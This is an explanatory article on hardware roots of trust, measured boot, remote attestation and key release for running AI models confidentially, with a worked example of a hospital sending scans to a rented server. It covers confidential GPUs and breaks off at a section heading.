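# Hardware roots of trust for AI systems in regulated sectors

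## What is a hardware root of trust?

A hardware root of trust is the hardware, with its built-in code and keys, that a computer system must rely on without being able to check it. It gives the machine a fixed starting point when it powers on, keeps secret keys out of the reach of ordinary software, and signs statements about what the machine is running so that someone elsewhere can assess them. Most laptops and servers now contain one, sometimes several, and designers have begun to put them into the processors that run AI models. They matter to hospitals, banks, public agencies and industrial firms because these organizations want to use AI on data they must protect, often on machines that belong to someone else.

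### Why the checking has to stop somewhere

A virus scanner relies on the operating system to show it what is on the disk, and the operating system relies on firmware, the low-level software stored on the machine's own chips that runs first and starts everything else. Whoever controls the firmware can therefore falsify the result of every check that runs above it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) cites LoJax, malware that came to light in August 2018. Because LoJax was stored in the firmware, it survived a reinstallation of the operating system and standard virus scans could not detect it. Putting the scanner in the firmware would not help much, since an attacker who can exploit the firmware can most likely bypass its security controls in the same way.

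Each component that checks another must itself be checked, so the chain has to end in a component that nothing checks, called the root. Engineers can choose where the chain ends and how much the root contains, and a smaller root leaves users with fewer components to trust without verification. Bartock and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue for ending the chain in hardware because attackers can modify software and firmware relatively easily, while a small hardware module that cannot change gives them far less to attack.

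NIST's online glossary gives two definitions of *roots of trust*. The first is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The second is highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design. NIST's *Hardware root of trust* entry narrows this to an inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information. A hardware root nearly always contains some code, either fixed in the chip or controlled by the chip's maker.

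According to AKIT's *root of trust* entry, in an Estonian dictionary of information security, ISO/IEC 11889 and 27070 define a root as a component that always has to behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. ISO/IEC 11889 is the standard for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and measurements and signs reports about them. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, also states that roots "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable".

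Buyers cannot observe whether a root of trust is behaving properly, but they can find out how its maker built it, for instance from a certificate that names the manufacturer and the level of outside evaluation the part has passed. For the first code that runs, the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that trust rests on the manufacturer's reputation. The part that users must trust without checking can also shrink. Users could long only assume that a TPM was running the firmware its maker intended, but the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) announced a way to verify this cryptographically. That verification still depends on a smaller part of the TPM that nobody checks.

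### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash. The hash therefore works well as a fingerprint for the file. Engineers call a recorded hash of software or configuration a measurement.

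A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this message. The signature does not show whose key it is, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. A checker who does not know the certificate's signer can ask for the signer's own certificate, and continue up this certificate chain until reaching a key that the checker already accepts, often the chip maker's.

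A chain of trust is a start-up sequence, beginning at the root of trust, in which each component checks or records the next before running it. The root checks or records the first firmware, that firmware does the same for the program that loads the operating system, and so on, as far up as the designers choose. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) warns against confusing the chain with the root. A machine performs secure boot if it refuses to run software without an accepted signature, and measured boot if it records what ran, without necessarily blocking anything.

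### Measuring, storing and reporting

The Trusted Computing Group requires a trusted platform to have three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement takes the first fingerprints, or measurements. It is typically the main processor, running the first instructions after a reset, before any other code can interfere. The root of trust for storage keeps those measurements and secret keys in memory that nothing else can access directly. The root of trust for reporting signs a digest of the stored values with a key tied to the hardware, so that an outsider can tell a genuine report from a forgery. Remote attestation means sending such a report to a distant party, who decides whether to trust the machine.

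Different parts often do these jobs. In a PC, the processor takes the measurements, and the TPM stores and reports them. Security therefore also depends on the connection between the two, which the Trusted Computing Group counts among the building blocks that must work correctly. The group also calls for proof that the TPM belongs to the machine, since a genuine TPM could otherwise sign a valid report about the wrong computer. An additional certificate from the platform manufacturer provides that proof.

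Roots of trust in data-centre designs have additional functions. *Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's specification for a root of trust inside server chips, follows NIST guidance in naming separate roots for authenticating firmware updates, detecting corrupted firmware and restoring it.

A hardware root of trust does not make the software good. The Trusted Computing Group defines trust as an expectation of behaviour, and remarks that we expect a thief to behave like a thief. A root that works perfectly can sign an accurate report that a machine is running malware.

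### The forms it takes

The main forms differ in where they sit and in how much they share with the rest of the machine.

| Form | Where it sits | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | Separate chip on the mainboard | Stores one machine's keys and measurements and signs reports |
| Integrated TPM | Dedicated circuits within a larger chip | Same |
| Firmware TPM | Code on a processor that also does other work | Same |
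| DICE | A secret and a little fixed code within a chip | Gives the device an identity that changes with its software |
| Server security controller | Separate chip on the server board | Guards, updates and restores the server's firmware |
| Root inside a processor or AI accelerator | Block within the chip | Measures that chip's firmware and holds its identity |
| Hardware security module (HSM) | Separate tamper-resistant device | Keeps an organisation's keys and uses them without releasing them |

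A discrete TPM is a tiny computer with its own processor, a small permanent memory, registers for measurements, circuits for standard cryptography, a secure clock and a random number generator, according to *TALUS* (2023). Stremlau, in *Protecting IoT Ecosystems and AI Leveraging TCG Standards*, says it costs about a dollar and draws about a tenth of a watt. A firmware TPM offers the same functions without a dedicated chip. Intel's version runs inside the management engine, a small processor in the company's chipsets. *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) points out that firmware TPMs have no storage of their own and depend on other parts of the platform for it. The survey rates virtual TPMs, which are software-only and serve virtual machines, as about as secure as firmware TPMs.

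Sources disagree about which form is safest. Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* ranks the discrete TPM as the most secure, because its makers design and evaluate the whole chip to withstand tampering, while an integrated TPM resists software bugs but has no specific protection against tampering. The CHIPS Alliance argues that in data centres a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate root with an interposer, a device that sits on the wires between chips, and that a root embedded in the processor is much harder to defeat. The two positions are compatible because they concern different attacks. A discrete chip may be very hard to open even though its wires are exposed on the board. An attack on the wires is probably the greater risk for a server in somebody else's building.

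DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, suits devices too small or cheap for a TPM, and also single components inside a large machine. The Trusted Computing Group describes its needs as a small region of unchangeable code and a hardware secret. The factory typically writes that secret, a random number, into fuses on the chip. After every reset the engine hashes the first piece of software due to run, mixes the hash with the secret, shuts off access to the secret, erases any traces of it from memory and hands over the result. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives this as one permitted formula:

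CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

The engine computes the compound device identifier (CDI) by applying HMAC, a keyed hash function, to the unique device secret (UDS) and H(FMC), a hash of the first measured code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the CDI to the secret. If malware replaces the first measured code, H(FMC) changes, so the malware receives a different CDI and cannot obtain the old one. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, which manufacturers have to plan for. The engine's own code is not an input to this calculation, which leaves a very small part of the device where changes can go undetected. Some manufacturers can update that code without changing the CDI, and the specification explicitly says that customers have to trust whatever protects those updates.

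Server security controllers are separate chips that manage the firmware of a whole board. The *Caliptra* specification allows for one to handle updates and recovery, while the root of trust inside the processor only measures firmware and identifies the device. Google's Titan M has a similar role in Pixel phones, and *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes OpenTitan, an open-source chip, as a descendant of Titan M.

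The term HSM usually means a device that protects an organisation's keys, such as those a bank uses to sign transactions, whereas a TPM belongs to one machine and reports on it. The terms overlap, however, and Bartock and colleagues class the TPM as a special type of HSM.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the rest of the machine. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* distinguishes a TEE, which protects particular code and data, from a hardware root of trust, which provides the foundation for the entire system. A TEE still needs a hardware root, because outsiders have no reason to trust its protection unless it can be verified through a key in the hardware. AMD's processors are an early example. *ISA-Based Trusted Network Functions And Server Applications In The Untrusted Cloud* (2018) describes a security subsystem in these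 processors that generates keys, takes part in start-up, protects memory against physical attack and supports encrypted virtual machines.

A virtual machine is a computer created in software that shares physical hardware with others. The hypervisor, the program that divides up the hardware, can normally access the virtual machine, and so can whoever runs the hypervisor. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and isolates it from the host's operator. Confidential computing means using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect data while a machine is processing it.

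A hardware root of trust can help reduce the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that only the customer can read the customer's data, the trusted computing base on an ordinary cloud server includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the provider's administrative tools and the customer's own software. A confidential virtual machine is meant to remove the hypervisor and the provider's tools from that list. The processor and its root of trust remain, as does everything the customer runs inside the virtual machine.

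### From the laptop to the AI accelerator

The TPM came first. An alliance of hardware and software companies published a specification in January 2001, IBM put hardware based on it into the ThinkPad T30 laptop in 2002, and the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. Stremlau counts more than a billion devices with a TPM, including PCs, servers, printers and industrial systems. Version 2.0 of the standard let makers choose their algorithms, whereas version 1.2 had tied them to two. That flexibility is useful now because the recent 1.85 edition adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims*.

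One TPM on the mainboard suited a PC with one owner, but a cloud server has many customers, and its drives, network cards and accelerators all run their own firmware. In October 2022, Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* announced Caliptra, a root of trust to build into the chips in all such devices, which Microsoft had designed with experts from AMD, Google and NVIDIA. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reported that the consortium behind Caliptra finished version 1.0 in April 2024. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. The CHIPS Alliance lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed to using it.

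ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published a standard specifically for AI hardware, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). It describes a machine with at least two roots of trust. One is usually on the motherboard and the other is in the AI accelerator, and each stores and reports measurements for its own side of the machine. The initial boot code is stored inside the main processor and inside the accelerator chip. An outsider who wants to know what an AI server is running therefore has to collect reports from both roots.

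### What an AI operator protects, and from whom

Suppose a hospital sends scans to a software company's diagnostic model, which runs in a cloud provider's data centre. The hospital wants to keep the scans confidential. The company wants nobody to copy the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both care about the integrity of the computation, meaning that the answer should come from the agreed model, unaltered, working on the scans the hospital sent.

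ETSI requires platforms to keep models and datasets confidential in transit and in storage. It also requires secure boot, but only recommends checking that the model itself is intact before it starts answering. A platform could therefore meet the standard, boot correctly and still load a model that somebody had altered.

The most obvious adversary is an outsider who breaks in over the network. Other customers of the same cloud also count as outsiders, and ETSI requires that none of them can reach another's content. The cloud operator's administrators, by contrast, have legitimate access to the host. Bartock and colleagues note that moving to the cloud introduces these third-party administrators and leaves the customer with less visibility into, and control over, the machines. An insider with physical access, such as a data centre technician, can also remove memory modules or attach probes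 to the board. The CHIPS Alliance plans for an attacker who probes a chip's pins or disturbs its voltage, but excludes attacks that require opening the chip's package.

Who counts as an insider depends on whose asset is at stake. If a software company installs its model on a server in a hospital, the hospital's staff have physical access to the machine that stores the company's weights. Partly for this case, ETSI recommends tying decryption to particular hardware, so that a model runs only on designated devices. The Trusted Computing Group describes a working example that uses a firmware TPM. An AI application stays encrypted and locked to one device until trusted code in a secure enclave verifies it, decrypts it and loads it into memory.

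A machine can be compromised in the supply chain before it arrives. Bartock and colleagues describe attackers intercepting deliveries and replacing genuine hardware or firmware with malicious versions, and the CHIPS Alliance includes malicious manufacturing that targets the secret from which a chip derives its identity. Certificates and measurements can expose many swaps, but they offer little protection against a dishonest maker of the root itself, because a root of trust is by definition a component whose misbehaviour nobody can detect.

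## How does a machine prove what software it is running?

When the machine powers on, it hashes each program before running it and stores the hash where later programs cannot change it. The hardware then signs the stored hashes, and a remote verifier compares them with the hashes of software it has approved. If they match, the verifier can send the machine a secret, such as the decryption key for a batch of medical scans.

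### Secure boot and measured boot

A machine with secure boot stores the public keys of the suppliers whose software it accepts. Each component checks the signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. With measured boot, each component hashes the next one and stores the hash, then runs that component whatever the hash is. Bartock and colleagues describe a root of trust for verification, which checks the first component before passing control to it, and a separate root of trust for measurement, which sends the first hash to the TPM. One machine can use both methods, and some machines also restore a known-good copy of their firmware when a check fails.

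Secure boot keeps a lot of malicious software from starting, but it is of limited use to anyone checking the machine from outside. A supplier signs many versions of a program, and the machine will still run those found to have security holes unless someone has revoked them. A hospital that rents a server also cannot tell whether secure boot is on by seeing the server start, because it starts either way. Measured boot records what software started, without blocking malware. The hospital can request that record and apply its own rule, such as accepting only one exact version.

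The record is reliable only if the machine hashes each component before running it. Otherwise, a malicious boot loader (the program that loads the operating system) could store the hash of a clean copy in place of its own. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three layers: start-up firmware in read-only memory, a boot loader and an operating system kernel. The firmware measures the boot loader, which then measures the kernel. The boot loader must not be able to alter the firmware's record of it.

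A malicious boot loader can still record a false hash for the kernel, but the record already contains the boot loader's own hash. Anyone reading the record should therefore start at the bottom and distrust everything above the first bad value. The Trusted Computing Group likewise calls for assessing components in the order in which they depend on each other. According to Bartock and colleagues, a practical drawback of the read-only firmware at the bottom is that nobody can patch it if its code is truly fixed.

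### How one register records a whole start-up

A TPM has little memory, so it does not store a list of everything that ran. It has a small set of platform configuration registers, and software cannot simply write a value into them. Software can only *extend* a register, which means asking the TPM to carry out this calculation:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement once it has been added, because the hash is one-way.

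As a simplified example, suppose hashes are two digits long and H means "divide by 97 and keep the remainder". The firmware has the hash 41, the boot loader 17 and the operating system 85, and the register starts at 00. Extending the register with the firmware's hash joins 00 and 41 into 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. Joining 41 and the boot loader's 17 gives 4117, which leaves 43. Joining 43 and the operating system's 85 gives 4385, which leaves 20. Anyone who has approved these three components will expect the register to end at 20.

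| Start-up | Measurements, in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 41, 17, 85 | 41, 43, **20** |
| Altered boot loader | 41, 73, 85 | 41, 02, **91** |
| Last two components swapped | 41, 85, 17 | 41, 14, **59** |

In the second row, the operating system is approved, but the final value is wrong because the boot loader's hash went into the calculation earlier. In the third row, all three hashes are approved and only their order differs.

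The toy function would offer no protection, because malware that found the register at 91 could extend it with 38. 9138 leaves a remainder of 20, so the register would again hold the expected value. A real TPM typically uses 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a number that would restore the expected value. Restarting the machine resets the register but also restarts the measurements from the beginning.

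A wrong final value shows that something differs but not what, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements in order. The log needs no special protection because whoever checks it repeats the calculation entry by entry, and the result won't match the value in the register if somebody has edited an entry. Several firmware modules can share a register, according to Bartock and colleagues, and a Trusted Computing Group specification for PCs specifies which firmware's measurements go into which register, which helps narrow down a mismatch.

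### DICE: a secret that depends on the code

DICE, the scheme for devices without a TPM, mixes each measurement into a secret instead of recording it in a register. The DICE engine first derives the compound device identifier (CDI) from the unique device secret (UDS) and a measurement of the first code, then passes the CDI to that code. The Trusted Computing Group renamed this code from "first mutable code" to "first measured code" because on some devices nobody can change it after manufacture.

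The same step can repeat all the way up. In the version that the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes, each stage treats the CDI it receives as its own device secret and combines it with the hash of the next program:

CDI₁ = KDF(UDS, H(first program))

CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, H(second program))

CDI₃ = KDF(CDI₂, H(third program))

A key derivation function (KDF) computes a new secret from an existing secret and another input. As with the TPM register, each value depends on everything before it and on the order. Unlike a register value, which can be public, a CDI stays secret, so it can be used to produce keys.

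If an attacker alters the second program, CDI₁ stays the same because the first program has not changed, but CDI₂ and CDI₃ change. The altered program also cannot compute the old CDI₂, as long as the first program erased CDI₁ before handing over control. At the lowest level, Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* requires that changeable software never have access to the device secret. The Trusted Computing Group extends this to debugging. If the device starts with its debug port enabled, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value, so a device in debug mode cannot pass for the same device in normal use.

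In Android's version, each stage derives a key pair and signs a certificate for the next stage. The certificate contains the next stage's public key and measurement, and the mode in which the device started. An outsider can check the software by having the running program sign a message, then following the certificates back towards the manufacturer and reading the measurement in each one. Altered code gets a different secret, and therefore a different key, so it cannot sign as the program it replaced. This depends on the approved code keeping its secret. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker may be able to impersonate a device that leaks the CDI of authorised code.

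### Who does what in remote attestation

The paper by Birkholz and colleagues is also known as RFC 9334, its number in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. It defines the roles and messages that most later work uses, but it does not define a protocol. In its opening examples, which come from regulated sectors, a bank's system might refuse to transact with another system, and a healthcare system might refuse to send it patient records, unless the other system is known to be in a good state.

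The machine being examined is the *attester*. It produces *evidence*, which consists of signed measurements and other statements about its condition. The *verifier* evaluates the evidence and issues a signed attestation result. The *relying party* uses that result to decide, for example, whether to send the patient records.

The verifier needs information from two sources. An *endorser*, usually the hardware manufacturer, vouches for facts that the evidence cannot establish, such as that a particular signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. A *reference value provider* supplies the known-good measurements that the verifier compares with the evidence. One manufacturer may fill both roles, but on an AI server the chip maker can usually vouch only for the chip and its firmware, so whoever built the model software has to supply its hashes.

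Birkholz and colleagues write that "root of trust" usually refers to the components that need an endorsement because no evidence exists about them. In practice, the regress from the previous section ends at the bottom of the chain, where a manufacturer's certificate takes the place of a measurement.

An endorsed device may still be refused access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The verifier and the relying party therefore each apply a policy, and the two can differ. A verifier might report that a server is genuine and up to date, but a hospital might still refuse it because the contract covers other servers.

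The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, then shows the result to each relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is efficient for a machine that deals with many relying parties in a short time. A hospital about to release a key will probably prefer the background check, because it can ask for a new assessment each time.

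### Signature, freshness and comparison

The attestation key is the private key that signs the evidence. In a TPM, it signs a quote, which is a report on the chosen registers. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate chain back to an endorser it already accepts, and confirms that nobody has revoked any certificate in the chain.

A report's signature remains valid after the machine's software changes, so a dishonest administrator could save a report on Monday while the server runs approved software, load altered software on Tuesday, and send Monday's report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends the attester an unpredictable number, called a *nonce*, which the attester must include in the data the hardware signs. If the report comes back with the right nonce and a valid signature, the hardware must have signed it after the verifier chose the nonce.

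Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. The attester can add the time to its evidence, but this requires a trustworthy clock, which many trusted execution environments lack. Alternatively, a central service can periodically send everyone a new identifier, and evidence counts as fresh if it includes the current one. The verifier then doesn't have to track a nonce for every request, but an attacker who delays the identifiers sent to a verifier can make it accept old evidence.

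A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be old. For example, a server that started in March can sign its measurements from that startup with a nonce issued today. The Trusted Computing Group calls evidence stale if the software has changed since it was measured, as happens when an update service patches a running system. The attester then has to measure again, so some designs repeat the whole procedure at intervals. A nonce also doesn't show which machine answered, so an attacker may be able to relay the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere.

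The verifier then compares the evidence with the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy to require an exact match or to accept a range of values or any member of a set. A verifier might require one exact hash for the program that handles patient data, but accept any processor firmware from a certain version upwards. Evidence can also include something that no reference value covers, such as a plugged-in storage device, and the relying party may refuse access because of it.

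A quote can also include evidence about things other than software. Bartock and colleagues describe asset tags, which an operator assigns to a server to record, for example, its location or its suitability for health records covered by US privacy law. The TPM stores a hash of the tag and includes it in the quote. The signature protects the tag against later changes, but the tag will still be wrong if the operator entered the wrong location.

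Reference values have a similar weakness, because a match shows only that the machine started software that somebody put on the approved list. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is linked to something real, such as an audit. Since nobody can audit everything, the article suggests that all customers share the results of one vetted audit, or that vendors publish the programs they deploy, along with a tamper-resistant log of what they published. The log prevents an operator from deploying a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, but it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the program.

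According to the same article, the verifier must have something to grant or withhold. If it only writes results to a log that nobody reads, attestation has no effect on security. The most useful thing to withhold is a decryption key, because a machine without the key cannot read the data, whatever software it is running.

### Sealing and key release

A TPM can withhold a secret by itself if the secret is *sealed*, meaning encrypted so that the TPM will decrypt it only while certain registers hold certain values. Arthur and Challener describe the general mechanism, in which register values are part of the policy that controls access to other objects in the TPM. In the toy example, the owner would seal a disk key to the register value 20. With the altered boot loader, the register ends at 91, so the TPM does not release the key.

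Sealing needs no network or verifier. It fits what the Trusted Computing Group calls implicit attestation, in which a device proves its state by using a capability that only works in that state. The tutorial *DICE Security Guide* indicates that DICE devices can achieve much the same with keys derived from the CDI. If the code is altered, the device derives a different key, which cannot decrypt the old data.

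Legitimate updates change the register just as malware does, so the owner has to seal the secret again to the new value or keep a recovery key. Sealing is manageable for a laptop's own disk but poorly suited to a hospital that rents whichever server is free, because the hospital would have to seal its keys to each server's TPM in advance.

The alternative is to keep the key outside the machine and release it only after a successful attestation. Bartock and colleagues describe a *key broker*, a service that sits in front of an organisation's key store and applies a release policy to every request. The owner can change the policy at any time, for instance to stop releasing keys to a software version with a newly discovered flaw. Auditors can also use the release records to confirm that only compliant machines had access to the data. But the owner has to keep the broker secure and available,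 because no new machine can start work without it.

The key must then reach the approved software without the server's operator being able to read it. In the usual solution, which Bartock and colleagues describe, the software in the trusted execution environment generates a key pair, and the signed evidence includes the public key or a hash of it. The relying party uses that public key to encrypt the key it is sending, and only the software holding the private key can decrypt it. An operator who substitutes a different public key gets nothing, because the substitute does not match the evidence.

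A broker can tell two programs apart only if the evidence differs between them. When a confidential virtual machine launches, the processor hashes its contents. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) write in *C8s* that, in the system designed by their company, Confidential.ai, this hash covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and user programs. It does not cover software loaded after launch. This matters because many cloud operators start a general-purpose machine and then load applications into it in packages called containers.

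Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two applications on one such machine have identical attestations even though they run different code, so a broker that checked only the launch measurement would give either of them the other's secrets. The company therefore gives each application its own identity, based on the code it runs. An application that differs from the approved one, or that starts with different settings, can obtain the encrypted model weights but not the key. A simpler solution is to put everything that matters into the image measured at launch, as in the following example.

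### Example: a hospital's scans on a rented server

The hospital from the previous section now wants to use an approved version of the software company's diagnostic model to read its scans on a server it rents from a cloud provider. Neither the provider nor the company should see the scans, and the company still wants to protect its model weights.

The company builds an image for a confidential virtual machine. The image contains the firmware, an operating system, the program that runs the model and a settings file with the hash of the approved weights. An auditor chosen by the hospital examines the image, checks that it sends scans only back to the hospital, and confirms its launch measurement, which becomes the reference value.

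The company encrypts the weights and puts the key in its own key broker. The hospital does the same with the scans. The provider stores both sets of encrypted files, which it can copy but cannot read.

In the terms of RFC 9334, the virtual machine and the processor under it are the attester. The chip maker is the endorser, and the software company is the reference value provider. The verifier is an attestation service that both the hospital and the company accept, and their two key brokers are the relying parties. A run then goes as follows:

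1. The provider starts the image. The processor hashes the contents, encrypts the memory and lets the virtual machine run.
2. The virtual machine generates a key pair and asks the hospital's broker for the key to the scans.
3. The broker obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it on.
4. The virtual machine hands the nonce and a hash of its public key to the processor. The processor signs both, together with the launch measurement, its own firmware version and whether debugging is on.
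5. The virtual machine sends this evidence and its public key to the broker, which forwards them to the verifier.
6. The verifier makes its checks and returns a signed result that includes the public key.
7. The broker applies the hospital's policy, encrypts the scan key with that public key and sends it.
8. The virtual machine goes through steps 2 to 7 again with the company's broker, using a new nonce, and receives the key to the weights.
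9. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the one in the settings file and loads the model.
10. It decrypts the scans, runs the model and encrypts the findings with the scan key, which only the hospital and the virtual machine have.

The table lists the checks in roughly the order in which they happen.

| Check | Who makes it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image do only what the company claims? | The hospital's auditor, in advance | Software that would leak the scans |
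| Do the certificates lead to the chip maker, with none revoked? | Verifier | An imitation chip, or one whose key has leaked |
| Does the signature on the evidence fit the attestation key? | Verifier | Forged or edited evidence |
| Is the nonce the one issued for this request? | Verifier | An old report sent again |
| Is the processor's firmware recent enough, and is debugging off? | Verifier | Known security holes, or memory open to inspection |
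| Does the launch measurement equal the reference value? | Verifier | Altered or unapproved software |
| Does the public key match the hash in the evidence? | Verifier | A key substituted by the provider |
| Is the result recent, and did the agreed verifier sign it? | Each key broker | A forged or outdated result |
| May this image read these scans? | The hospital's broker | Approved software put to a use the hospital has not agreed to |
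| Does the licence cover this use of the weights? | The company's broker | Unlicensed use of the model |
| Do the weights match the hash in the settings file? | The program in the virtual machine | An altered or substituted model |
| Are the scans exactly as the hospital encrypted them? | The program in the virtual machine | Scans altered in storage |
| Do the findings decrypt correctly with the scan key? | The hospital | Findings altered or invented on the way back |

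The program inside the rented machine checks the weights against an expected hash in the settings file. The hospital can rely on that check only because the launch measurement covers both the program and the file. If the file were not covered, the provider could replace the model and edit the hash to match. ETSI only recommends such a check, so a hospital that wants it should ask for it. The hash identifies the weights but does not show how well the model reads scans. If the server runs the model on an AI accelerator, the verifier also has to evaluate that chip's own evidence.

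Suppose one of the provider's administrators adds a few lines to the program so that it copies every scan to a disk. The launch measurement changes, the verifier reports a mismatch, and neither broker releases its key, so both sets of files stay encrypted. The administrator can still refuse to start the machine, and Asad and colleagues state explicitly that trusted execution environments do not protect against such denial of service.

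Like the administrator's change, a security patch from the software company gives the image a new measurement, so the hospital's broker will refuse the image until the auditor has examined the patch and the hospital has approved the new value. Meanwhile, the hospital must either run the old version, with its known vulnerability, or stop the service. If it instead accepted any image the company had signed, patches would go through at once, but the hospital would be trusting the company with its scans and no longer reviewing each version. A fast approval process is probably better for most hospitals.

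Approving the right version does not protect a key after its release. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, and the hospital cannot take back a key that the virtual machine already has. The hospital can limit the damage by encrypting each batch of scans with a different key and requiring a new attestation before releasing each key. An attacker who takes over the machine then has the keys to the batches it has already received, but cannot obtain the next key if the takeover shows up in the new evidence. An attack on the running program would not show up in a measurement taken only at launch, so the hospital should also have the virtual machine restarted from the approved image at regular intervals.

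## How is the proof extended to the processors that run AI models?

The hospital's model in the previous section ran inside a confidential virtual machine, which protects only the main processor (the CPU) and its memory. Large AI models mostly run on GPUs (graphics processing units), separate chips with their own memory and firmware. If the virtual machine passes scans and model weights to an ordinary GPU, the cloud provider's administrators can read them there. To prevent this, the GPU needs its own root of trust and an encrypted connection to the virtual machine, and the verifier needs evidence that the GPU is connected to that virtual machine.

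### Why protecting the CPU is not enough

A confidential virtual machine can use a disk or a network card without trusting it, because it encrypts the data first and the device can store or forward it without the key. A GPU, however, has to calculate with the data, so the weights, the input data and the program must all be in plaintext in its memory while it works (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

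Data travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, and an attacker who controls the host or attaches a probe to the wires can read or alter the traffic. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. If the GPU is in its normal mode, the host's administrators can read and change its control registers and memory without a probe, through address ranges that the GPU exposes to the host.

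Researchers proposed protected GPUs several years before anyone could buy one. Graviton, a 2018 design, changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could only emulate the change because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial protected GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU's protection requires a confidential virtual machine on a CPU that supports Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

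NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host's software, intercepts traffic to the GPU, replaces its firmware or moves it to another virtual machine. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design but leaves out many details, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers, the programs that operate the GPU, to log what passed between the virtual machine and the chip. They also intercepted the closed-source programs' calls to an encryption library and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

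### How the GPU starts in confidential mode

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each chip. An administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU card, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The security processors then start one after another, in an order that Gu and colleagues take from an NVIDIA engineer's message on the company's developer forum:

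1. Some boards have a separate root-of-trust chip, made by Microchip. This chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, and so does fixed code inside the GPU.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine sends the Foundation Security Processor the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware and lets it run. The first part then loads and checks the rest.
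3. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, a security processor that checks and decrypts incoming commands and wipes memory after use.

The firmware in the second step comes with the driver package and passes through memory the host can change, so the GPU depends on these signature checks to reject altered firmware.

During start-up, the driver and the GPU System Processor also agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol for authenticating devices and opening encrypted sessions with them. Both sides derive 44 keys from the secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic to SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the circuits that move large blocks of data. Each engine has two keys for ordinary programs and two for the operating system kernel, one for each direction.

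*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data then travel. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a *bounce buffer*, an area of shared memory that the host can read. To send a scan, the virtual machine encrypts it, adds an authentication tag and puts the result in the buffer. A copy engine fetches the encrypted scan, checks the tag and decrypts the scan into protected GPU memory. If the host has changed even one byte, the tag doesn't match. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a copy of an old message fails the same check.

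### The firewall around the GPU's memory

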